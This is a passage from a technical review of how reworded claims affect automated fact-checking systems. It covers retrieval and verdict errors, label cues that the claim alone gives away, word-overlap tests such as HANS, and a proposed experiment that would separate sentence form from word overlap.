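The same formula shows why a small fall in recall does little damage. If the rewrite also lowered $r$ from 50 to 44 per cent, the loss would grow only from 10 to 11.6 points, because a claim that loses its evidence still has a 33 per cent chance of a correct verdict, down from 60 per cent.

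### Edits that damage the search

A search that ignores word order can still fail when a rewrite removes the words it relies on. Conversational wording cut one word-matching search's page recall from 90 to 72 per cent. By contrast, the older verifier in *DeSePtion* found most of the evidence for claims with rewritten dates but then misjudged it.

*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) tests claim matching, the search for an earlier fact-check that covers a new claim. Fact-checkers use it to avoid checking the same rumour twice. The task has no verdict step, so any drop in performance comes from the search.

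The search first ranks all the fact-checks with a retriever, then re-sorts the top 50 with a reranker, a model that needs more compute. Most of the 12 retrievers were embedding models, which do dense retrieval by comparing texts as lists of numbers.

GPT-4o wrote five edited versions of each claim and then, with a second prompt, rejected those that broke the rules. In a manual check, all the edits it had accepted were valid, but it had also rejected 44 per cent of the valid ones. An edit counted as valid if the old fact-check still applied, which is a looser standard than keeping the meaning. For example, one edit changes a claim that Covid-19 is "only as deadly as the seasonal flu" to compare it with the common cold instead. The researchers also negated claims, which changes their meaning.

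The table shows how much three of the edits changed the search score, which is mean average precision over the top 20 results. For a claim with one matching fact-check, the score is 100 when that fact-check comes first, 50 when it comes second, and 0 when it is outside the top 20. BM25 is a keyword search related to TF-IDF, mpnet is a small embedding model, and NV-Embed is a much larger one built from a language model. The CheckThat22 dataset matches tweets with short statements, and FactCheckTweet matches them with whole articles.

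| Edit | Retriever | CheckThat22, search | CheckThat22, reranked | FactCheckTweet, search | FactCheckTweet, reranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heaviest rewrite by GPT-4o | BM25 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −2.1 | +2.3 |
| | mpnet | +1.8 | −1.7 | −9.2 | −0.1 |
| | NV-Embed | −0.2 | −0.1 | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | BM25 | −5.0 | −2.3 | −11.1 | −0.9 |
| | mpnet | −8.5 | −6.3 | −8.6 | −4.5 |
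| | NV-Embed | −0.9 | −1.3 | −3.4 | +0.3 |
| All names replaced | BM25 | −12.4 | −3.2 | −19.2 | −19.1 |
| | mpnet | −9.8 | −1.3 | −3.7 | −10.5 |
| | NV-Embed | −0.3 | 0.0 | −13.0 | −11.7 |

Plain rewriting by GPT-4o did little harm after reranking. It sometimes helped, perhaps because the rewrite added words that also appeared in the fact-check. Pidgin rewrites lowered the scores of BM25 and mpnet more, and reranking recovered only part of mpnet's loss.

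Reranking also improves results for unedited claims, so its raw gain on edited claims overstates how much it offsets the edits. It raised mpnet's score on CheckThat22 claims with replaced names by 25.4 points, but it also raised the score on the original claims by about 17. The gap between the two narrowed by 8.5 points, from 9.8 to 1.3.

On FactCheckTweet, reranking did not recover the performance lost when names were replaced. Magomere and colleagues suggest that changes to names matter more when the target is a long article. Another possible reason is that some replacements changed the claim. Magomere and colleagues count changing "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study" as a valid edit, but it is reasonable for a search to rank the article about Harvard lower after that change.

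Capitalisation is a cleaner test because it almost never changes a claim's meaning. Putting whole claims in capitals lowered the score of the embedding model all-distilroberta-v1 by 35.4 points on CheckThat22. Its tokeniser, the program that splits text into units for the model, treats "FLU" and "flu" as different. The scores of BM25 and mpnet, which ignore capitals, did not drop. After reranking, the pipeline with all-distilroberta-v1 was still 25.5 points worse on claims in capitals, because a reranker can only sort the 50 candidates it receives and cannot restore a fact-check that the first search missed. Converting the claim to lower case first is an obvious remedy if the model handles lower-case text well.

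For other edits, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each claim in a standard form before the search. This raised mpnet's score from 66 to 75 on CheckThat22 claims with replaced names, and from 65 to 73 on Pidgin claims. Adding two kinds of extra training raised the scores to 89 and 87. NV-Embed scored 97 and 96 on the same claims without rewriting or extra training, but it is slower and needs more storage.

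### Informal claims and formal evidence

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers on four datasets. The researchers did not rewrite any claims, but the datasets differ in how closely the claims resemble their evidence. They measured this resemblance by dividing the number of words the claim and evidence share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The *Bullitt* claim and its evidence sentence share 7 of 17 distinct words, a score of 0.41.

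The averages were far lower, partly because the evidence texts are longer. SciFact, which pairs claims written by experts with scientific abstracts, averaged 0.087. ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with abstracts of similar length, averaged 0.047.

Their examples show that such differences in wording can mislead a verifier at both stages. One SciFact claim uses "inhibits" for a drug's effect on tumour growth, while the abstract uses "suppresses". The TF-IDF search missed the relevant sentence, and the verifier returned NOT ENOUGH INFO. A post about disappearing ice caps that began with "LOL" shared no words with the right abstract, and the search returned an unrelated one about sea temperatures.

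Usmanova and colleagues report that, in the verdict step, the two best systems from a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC often labelled informal paraphrases of scientific findings as NOT ENOUGH INFO, but they do not say how often. Their analysis used 40 sampled errors, which two language models sorted into real errors, wrong dataset labels and debatable cases. The models gave the same classification in 72 per cent of the cases, and both classified 38 per cent of the supposed errors as wrong labels or debatable. The examples therefore show plausible failures, but not how common each one is.

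The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Replacing retrieved evidence with the correct (oracle) evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models by 14 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. The ClimateCheck results complicate this conclusion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama labelled 52.6 per cent of its claims correctly with no evidence, but only 28.2 per cent with passages retrieved by BM25. Oracle evidence raised its accuracy by 14 points over passages retrieved by TF-IDF, a search method similar to BM25. If the gain over BM25 was about the same, the model reached only about 42 per cent with oracle evidence, which is worse than with none, and better search alone would not fix that.

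Usmanova and colleagues also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples of 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims. In the "two rounds" condition, the model could ask for a second search before answering. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| TF-IDF search | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| Two rounds of search | 47.6 | 56.4 |
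| Oracle | 87.3 | 70.9 |

On AVeriTeC, Claude gave 24 correct labels with TF-IDF evidence and 55 with oracle evidence. It gave 51 from the claim alone, so oracle evidence added only four. On ClimateCheck, oracle evidence added one. Most of the difference between oracle and retrieved evidence therefore comes from irrelevant passages making Claude's labels worse. A likely reason is that the prompt required Claude to judge the claim by the evidence, so it answered NOT ENOUGH INFO when the passages were unhelpful, even if it could label the claim correctly without them.

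Oracle tests are harder to interpret for recent models than for those of 2018, because recent models may be able to label a claim from memory. Their accuracy with oracle evidence may then stay high after a rewrite even when they fail to connect the new wording with the evidence. Also testing the rewritten claims without evidence would show how much of the score comes from memory.

### Following each claim through the system

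Average recall and average accuracy do not show whether the claims with missing evidence are also the ones with wrong labels. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 individual claims (100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC). For each claim, they recorded whether the correct evidence was in the collection, whether the search found it, and whether it was among the passages, at most eight, given to the verdict model. They also recorded the verdict before and after applying validation rules that replace a poorly justified verdict with NOT ENOUGH INFO.

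They ran the same verifier, built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, on two kinds of collection. The small collections contained only passages that annotators had marked as evidence, so the search could hardly fail to find evidence. The full collections contained all of FEVER's Wikipedia pages, or the complete set of archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. For claims that have evidence, the table groups the errors by where the evidence was lost.

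| Where the evidence was lost | Small collections | Full collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 (41%) |
| In the collection but not found | 0 | 28 (31%) |
| Found but not passed on | 2 (3%) | 3 (3%) |
| Technical failure | 4 (6%) | 2 (2%) |
| Not lost: wrong verdict on complete evidence | 56 (90%) | 20 (22%) |
| All errors | 62 | 90 |

With easy searches, nine tenths of the errors came after retrieval. With the full collections, the evidence was missing in almost three quarters of the cases. The missing evidence may not have caused those errors, since other passages may have been good enough.

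AVeriTeC accounts for most of the change. All 37 errors in the first row involve AVeriTeC claims with at least one cited web page missing from the archive. The researchers also had to measure AVeriTeC evidence as annotators' answers in the small collections but as whole web pages in the full ones.

The comparison is fairer for the Wikipedia claims. The verifier made 27 errors on those that had evidence in both conditions. In the full collections, only six AVeriTeC claims reached the verdict model with every cited page, so at least 14 of the 20 errors made with complete evidence must involve Wikipedia claims. The verdict step therefore accounted for at least half of the 27 errors even when the search covered more than five million pages.

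Better search did not reliably improve the verdicts either. On the full Wikipedia collection, keyword search retrieved complete evidence for 43 of 66 FEVER claims, and a hybrid of keyword and dense search did so for 54. But the verifier labelled 66 per cent of all the FEVER claims correctly with keyword search and 62 per cent with the hybrid.

### Errors that depend on wording

Few of the errors that Pavlíček and colleagues examined in detail came from paraphrase. In the small collections, the verifier wrongly answered NOT ENOUGH INFO for 33 SUPPORTED or REFUTED claims despite having the complete evidence. Two of these were FEVER2.0 claims that used "started living" to mean "was born", which the verdict model treated as ambiguous. In other cases, the model did not do a calculation or infer that a science fiction film was not a horror film. The researchers used Claude to categorize the errors,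 and no one checked the categories independently. They also did not reword the claims themselves, so the small number of paraphrase errors is weak evidence of how the verifier would respond to deliberate rewording.

In 18 of the 33 cases, the NOT ENOUGH INFO verdict came from the validation rules, which had replaced the verdict model's different answer. One rule triggers an extra check that the evidence identifies the speaker when a claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared". Across all 293 claims, it replaced ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. Two of those seven were on claims that did not report anyone's words. One was that a county's first coronavirus case "had been declared" by a certain date, and the other was that 35 per cent of revenue "goes to states".

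The extra check is a third place where a harmless rewrite could cause an error. Changing "confirmed" to "declared" in a claim could trigger it even if the search found the same evidence and the verdict model gave the same answer. A tester would see the verdict on a correct claim change to NOT ENOUGH INFO and might blame the search or the verdict model, unless the verifier had recorded the verdict before the check.

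The verifier sometimes changes its verdict even when the claim has not been rewritten. When the researchers ran it twice on the small collections, the verdict model received identical input for all 293 claims but changed its verdict on 20, although its settings should have made its output repeatable. Of those 20 changes, 11 made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the number of correct verdicts changed by only one on each dataset.

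This cancelling would not occur in an attack success rate, which counts only right answers that become wrong. The reported figures imply that 4 to 7 of the 215 right answers became wrong in the second run, which would be a success rate of 2 to 3 per cent for an attack that changed nothing. A tester can measure this background rate by running the original claims twice before trying any rewrites.

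## What the accuracy drops show about word matching

A drop in accuracy after a rewrite, even a drop well above the background rate, shows only that the new wording changed the verdicts. The verifier may be matching words instead of comparing meanings, as researchers often infer, but there are other possible causes, and each would produce a different pattern of errors.

### Four possible causes

A verifier that counts shared words answers SUPPORTED when the claim and the evidence have many words in common. A verifier may instead have learned the sentence forms of its training claims, so it handles "X is a Y" well but does badly when the same words are in an unusual order. It may also ignore the evidence and read the label off the claim, such as by answering REFUTED whenever the claim contains "did not". Or the verifier may be right, if the rewrite changed the claim's meaning but kept the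 original label.

| Cause | Reordering | Synonyms | Date changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting shared words | No loss if the words stay | Loss on SUPPORTED claims | Loss on SUPPORTED claims if a shared year disappears |
| Learned sentence forms | Loss | Loss if the word belonged to a stock phrase | Loss for unusual phrases, such as "4 years before 2005" |
| Reading the label off the claim | No loss unless a give-away phrase changes | No loss unless a give-away phrase changes | Little or no loss |
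| Wrong label on the rewrite | Small loss, since faults are few | Large loss if the program picks wrong senses | Loss for ranges, but not on SUPPORTED claims |

Accuracy drops after synonym swaps don't show whether a verifier relies on counting shared words or on learned sentence forms. Replacing "directed by" with "helmed by" removes a word that the claim shares with the evidence, but it also breaks up one of the most common phrases in FEVER's training claims. Comparing labels helps a little, because a verifier that counts shared words would answer SUPPORTED less often when fewer words match, which would hurt its accuracy on SUPPORTED claims but not on REFUTED ones. In *DeSePtion*, verifiers failed on 70 per cent of both SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims after word substitutions. The equal failure rates are only weak evidence against word counting, because the substitutions came from a search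 for any that would fool a model.

Date changes also require arithmetic, so a verifier that cannot subtract 4 from 2005 will fail on "4 years before 2005" whether or not it relies on word matching. Wrong labels are not the only cause of the failures, since the verifiers in *DeSePtion* also failed on 59 per cent of the SUPPORTED claims, whose labels stay correct after the date change. Writing "12" as "twelve" is a cleaner test of word matching because it removes a shared string and needs no arithmetic, and the language models in *NumPert* lost almost no accuracy from it.

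### Counting the words in the *Bullitt* claim

The claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" has five content words, which exclude words such as "is" and "by". The evidence sentence contains all of them except "movie". The rewrite "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" keeps all five and adds "called".

| | Original claim | Rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content words | 5 | 6 |
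| Content words also in the evidence | 4 | 4 |
| All words | 8 | 10 |
| All words also in the evidence | 7 | 7 |
| Shared words divided by distinct words in both texts | 0.41 | 0.37 |

A verifier that counted shared words would treat the two versions almost alike. It would probably answer SUPPORTED both times, which is wrong for this claim but would be right if the claim named Peter Yates instead. In either case, reordering would not lower its accuracy. Word overlap alone therefore cannot explain a drop from reordering, but unfamiliar sentence forms can.

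Some rewriting rules change how many words a claim shares with the evidence. "Bullitt was directed by Peter Yates" shares all four of its content words with the evidence, while "Peter Yates is the director of Bullitt" shares only three.

Word order can't be the whole explanation either. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, point out that the Decomposable Attention network uses no information about word order. Rearranging a claim's words would therefore leave its answer the same, and an unfamiliar sentence form could affect it only through unfamiliar words. Yet with oracle evidence, the network lost 12 points on the meaning-preserving rewrites. That loss must come from replaced words, faulty rewrites, and added words such as "exists" and "called".

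Added words could also affect the verdict because they have no match in the evidence. The *Bullitt* rewrite has three unmatched words, compared with one in the original. A network that reacted to unmatched words should become less likely to answer SUPPORTED.

### The answers that systems fell back on

On the rewritten claims, Enhanced ESIM mostly answered SUPPORTED, while the Transformer system mostly answered NOT ENOUGH INFO. Both systems received the same claims, so a change in the number of shared words does not easily explain why they erred in opposite directions. A better explanation is that each system defaults to a particular label when the wording is unfamiliar.

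Enhanced ESIM's accuracy fell from 68 per cent before the rewrite to 37 per cent after it. A system that had always counted shared words could also have given Enhanced ESIM's later answers, but it should have made most of the same errors before the rewrite. The later score was close to the 33 per cent that a program would have got by always answering SUPPORTED, since the test had equal numbers of the three labels. These figures include negated claims, and the researchers do not report how often each system chose each label, so the comparison is rough.

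The FEVER score favours systems that default to NOT ENOUGH INFO. A system that always gives that answer scores about 33 per cent on balanced data. One that always answers SUPPORTED must also return the right sentences, so if it finds them for 81 per cent of claims, as Enhanced ESIM did, it scores about 27 per cent. The 6-point difference comes only from the choice of label, since neither system understands the claims.

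The Transformer system did more than repeat one answer. It labelled 57 per cent of the rewritten claims correctly. Even if it got every NOT ENOUGH INFO claim right, it must also have got 36 per cent of the others right.

### Why negated claims suggested word matching

Thorne and colleagues suggested that the verifiers depended on word overlap, but they inferred this from most systems' larger losses on negated claims, not from meaning-preserving rewrites. Adding "not" to a claim reverses its label but leaves its other words in place, so a verifier that counts shared words will repeat its original answer and be wrong.

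A verifier that treats "not" as a sign of REFUTED would also fail on negations, but on different ones from a verifier that matches words. It would label "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" REFUTED, although the claim is SUPPORTED. It would correctly label "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Peter Yates" REFUTED, while the word-matching verifier would label it SUPPORTED. Comparing accuracy on supported and refuted negations would show which shortcut caused more errors, but Thorne and Vlachos report a single figure for both groups.

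### Labels that the claim gives away

FEVER's claims can reveal their labels. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster et al., 2019) trained BERT on the claims without any evidence, and the model labelled 61.7 per cent correctly. NSMN, which had evidence, scored only 8 points higher. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3 per cent.

To find the phrases responsible, they scored each phrase $w$ and label $l$ by

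$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

A phrase scores high for a label when it is common and makes that label much more likely than usual. For REFUTED, "did not" had the highest score, followed by "yet to", "does not", "refused to" and "failed to". In the training data, 83 per cent of the uses of "did not" were in REFUTED claims. Annotators had often made a claim false by negating it. Knowledge of the world contributed less, since another claim-only model scored 57.3 per cent with word vectors learned from large amounts of text and 54.1 per cent with random ones.

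The researchers then built a test set in which the claim alone does not help predict the label. One original claim was that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, which the evidence refuted by placing him in a Los Angeles street gang. They wrote a new claim, that he moved from Cuba to California at 15, and new evidence, that he was born in Havana and never left the country. The new evidence refutes the new claim but supports the original one, and the original evidence supports the new claim. Each claim therefore appears once as supported and once as refuted.

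They did this for 239 original pairs, which gave 956 pairs in all. Two people checked 285 of them and agreed with 94 per cent of the labels. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original FEVER data and on the newly made pairs, excluding NOT ENOUGH INFO claims.

| Verdict model | Original data | Balanced test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 |

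Guessing would score 50 per cent, but a model that read only the claims could do worse. The researchers started from pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly. If NSMN had used only the claims, it would wrongly give the original claim the same label with the new evidence. It would also mislabel one of the new claim's two pairs, leaving it right on one pair in three. NSMN's score of 58.7 per cent therefore suggests that it made some use of the evidence.

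Some of the drop may also have come from low word overlap. The set balances the words in the claims and the words in the evidence, but not how many words a claim shares with its evidence. The evidence that Williams was born in Havana and never left supports the claim that he stayed in Cuba, but the two sentences share little beyond his name, so a verifier that only counted shared words would also fail on this pair.

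Schuster and colleagues also retrained ESIM and BERT, giving more weight to training claims that contained a give-away phrase but didn't have the label that usually goes with it. This raised each model's accuracy on the balanced set by just over 3 points, about an eighth of the original drop. Either the reweighting was a weak remedy or give-away phrases caused only part of the drop.

Predicting the label from the claim alone is a serious fault, but it explains little of the damage from meaning-preserving rewrites. The *Bullitt* claim contains none of the top ten phrases and its rewrite adds none, so a verifier that relies on those phrases should give both the same label. Changing "did not" to "didn't" would remove the strongest cue, yet in *FACTEVAL* contractions lowered BERT's accuracy no more than writing numbers as words.

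How accurately a model can label claims without evidence depends on the dataset. In the comparison by Usmanova and colleagues, the most accurate system on ClimateCheck was the Longformer model, which was given only the claims and labelled 61.8 per cent of them correctly. It beat the two leading systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which used evidence. On SciFact, the trained claim-only models stayed below 47 per cent, while the better of those two systems reached 70.2 per cent.

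### Overlap tests for natural language inference

McCoy and colleagues tested word counting more directly. They built HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, but the first implies the second in only half the pairs. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that counts shared words will accept both inferences.

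HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, divided equally among three kinds of overlap. In the lexical overlap pairs, the second sentence reuses words from the first, in a different order or with gaps. In the subsequence pairs, the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, such as "The lawyer danced" from "The senator near the lawyer danced". In the constituent pairs, it is a complete grammatical unit within the first, such as "The actor slept" in "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist". The researchers chose nouns and verbs that could plausibly combine in any order, so a model could not succeed by rejecting odd statements.

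Four models trained on MNLI, a large inference dataset with sentences from several genres, accepted nearly all the pairs where the implication held. On pairs where it did not hold, Decomposable Attention and ESIM scored close to zero. BERT did somewhat better, but it got every pair wrong where the subject and object had changed places. MNLI encourages models to treat word overlap as a sign of implication, since it contains 2,158 training examples where a complete overlap of words goes with implication and only 261 where it does not.

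This result is relevant to FEVER because most of the 2018 systems use these networks or variants of them. But it predicts the opposite of what happened to the rewritten claims. A model that ignores who did what to whom should handle a harmless change from active to passive perfectly, as these models did on HANS. The FEVER networks lost accuracy on harmless rewrites even with oracle evidence, so they must have had some other weakness as well. They were also trained on different data, in which claims like the *Bullitt* one share most of their words with the evidence that refutes them.

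### Whether recent models still match words

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues gave part of HANS to language models that had no special training for it. *UNMASK* (2026) includes a new test of BERT after ordinary training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
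| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |

BERT still has the fault, so verifiers built on it probably do too. By 2024, GPT-4 no longer had the simplest form of it but still accepted about a quarter of the false subsequence pairs. Small recent models can also do badly. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the unmodified Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3 per cent on HANS, where guessing would score 50. That figure alone does not show whether the model accepted every pair or guessed.

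Stronger models still pick up cues in the claim. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from inference examples and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{changed}}$ are the model's accuracies before and after the removal, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. Removing nouns takes away much of what a person needs to judge the pair but leaves words such as "not".

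A model might do well on old examples because they were in its training data, so the researchers made 368 new ones from recent Wikipedia text. Some followed MNLI's style and included its usual cues, while others avoided the best-known cues. Eight language models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.7, kept 50 to 75 per cent of their advantage on the MNLI-style examples and 37 to 57 per cent on the others. When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed words such as "not", all seven models tested did better on the examples that avoided the best-known cues.

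With the sentences intact, the models labelled 93 to 98 per cent of the cue-free examples correctly. They can therefore compare the two sentences when the claim contains no easy cue, although these examples were fairly easy and most had been checked by only one person. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave open whether the models also use word overlap as a cue.

Word overlap clearly still matters for retrieval. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared a sentence with a true paraphrase and with a sentence that shared many of its words but meant something else. A model succeeded if it placed the original and its paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the misleading sentence. Two recent embedding models, the kind used in dense retrieval, were almost perfect when the misleading sentence named a different entity,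 but struggled when it changed only a property, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did something to whom. A search using such a model could rank a page with the right words above one with the right meaning, but distances between sentences do not show what a verdict model would answer.

Sentence patterns learned in training can also affect language models. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using one sentence pattern for each type of fact. They then changed the words and the pattern separately. The table gives the share of facts that the models completed correctly.

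| Wording | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms, same pattern | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Antonyms, same pattern | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrase, new pattern | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Synonyms barely affected accuracy while the pattern stayed the same, but paraphrases with a new pattern lowered it, though less in the larger models. The models also gave the old answer when antonyms destroyed the sentence's meaning. FEVER's claims are much more varied than this training data, so the experiment shows that the cause is possible but doesn't measure its effect on a verifier.

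### An experiment that would separate the causes

A tester could adapt Shaib and colleagues' method to claim verification by varying sentence form and word overlap independently. This is difficult when editing only the claim, because a synonym can change both. The tester could instead vary sentence form by editing the claim and word overlap by editing the evidence.

Two suitable claims are "Bullitt is a film directed by Peter Yates", which is SUPPORTED, and "Bullitt is a film directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which is REFUTED. The Wikipedia sentence contains every word of both claims, so a verifier that only counts shared words must get one wrong. Replacing "film" and "directed" in the evidence with "movie" and "helmed" lowers the overlap without changing the claims. The table shows how many of each claim's content words the evidence would contain.

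| Form of the claim | Original evidence | Edited evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Bullitt is a film directed by ..." | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| "There is a film directed by ... called Bullitt" | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Let $A_{FH}$ and $A_{FL}$ be the accuracy on the familiar form with high and low overlap, and $A_{UH}$ and $A_{UL}$ the accuracy on the unfamiliar form. The two effects are

$$\text{form} = \frac{(A_{FH}-A_{UH}) + (A_{FL}-A_{UL})}{2}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{(A_{FH}-A_{FL}) + (A_{UH}-A_{UL})}{2}$$

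The tester should calculate the accuracy drops separately for each label. If a verifier only counted shared words, changing the sentence form would barely affect its accuracy, while lowering the word overlap would reduce its accuracy on SUPPORTED claims and might raise it on REFUTED ones. A verifier that had learned sentence forms would show a clear effect of form and little effect of overlap. A verifier that predicted the label from the claim would keep much of its accuracy when the tester removed the evidence.

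The edited evidence might cause errors merely because "helmed" is a rare word. To check this, the tester could add claims that already contain "movie" and "helmed", so that the same edit increases the word overlap between claim and evidence. If accuracy then rose on the SUPPORTED claims in this group, the rarity of "helmed" could not explain the errors.

Several people would have to label each pair of claim and evidence without seeing the intended label, so that the tester could drop pairs whose meaning had changed. The tester should also check that word overlap does not predict the labels across the whole set. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, did this by guessing implication for the pairs with the highest overlap, contradiction for the middle and neither for the lowest. The guesses were right for 54 per cent of its ordinary examples but only 40 per cent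 of its hard ones.

The test would need about 850 claims for each label to measure the difference in accuracy to within 3 points, if changing the form switched a fifth of the answers between right and wrong. The tester would also need to know which forms are familiar to each system. For the 2018 systems, counting patterns in FEVER's training claims would be enough. For language models, the tester would need access to the training text, which is public for OLMo 3 but not for most of the others.
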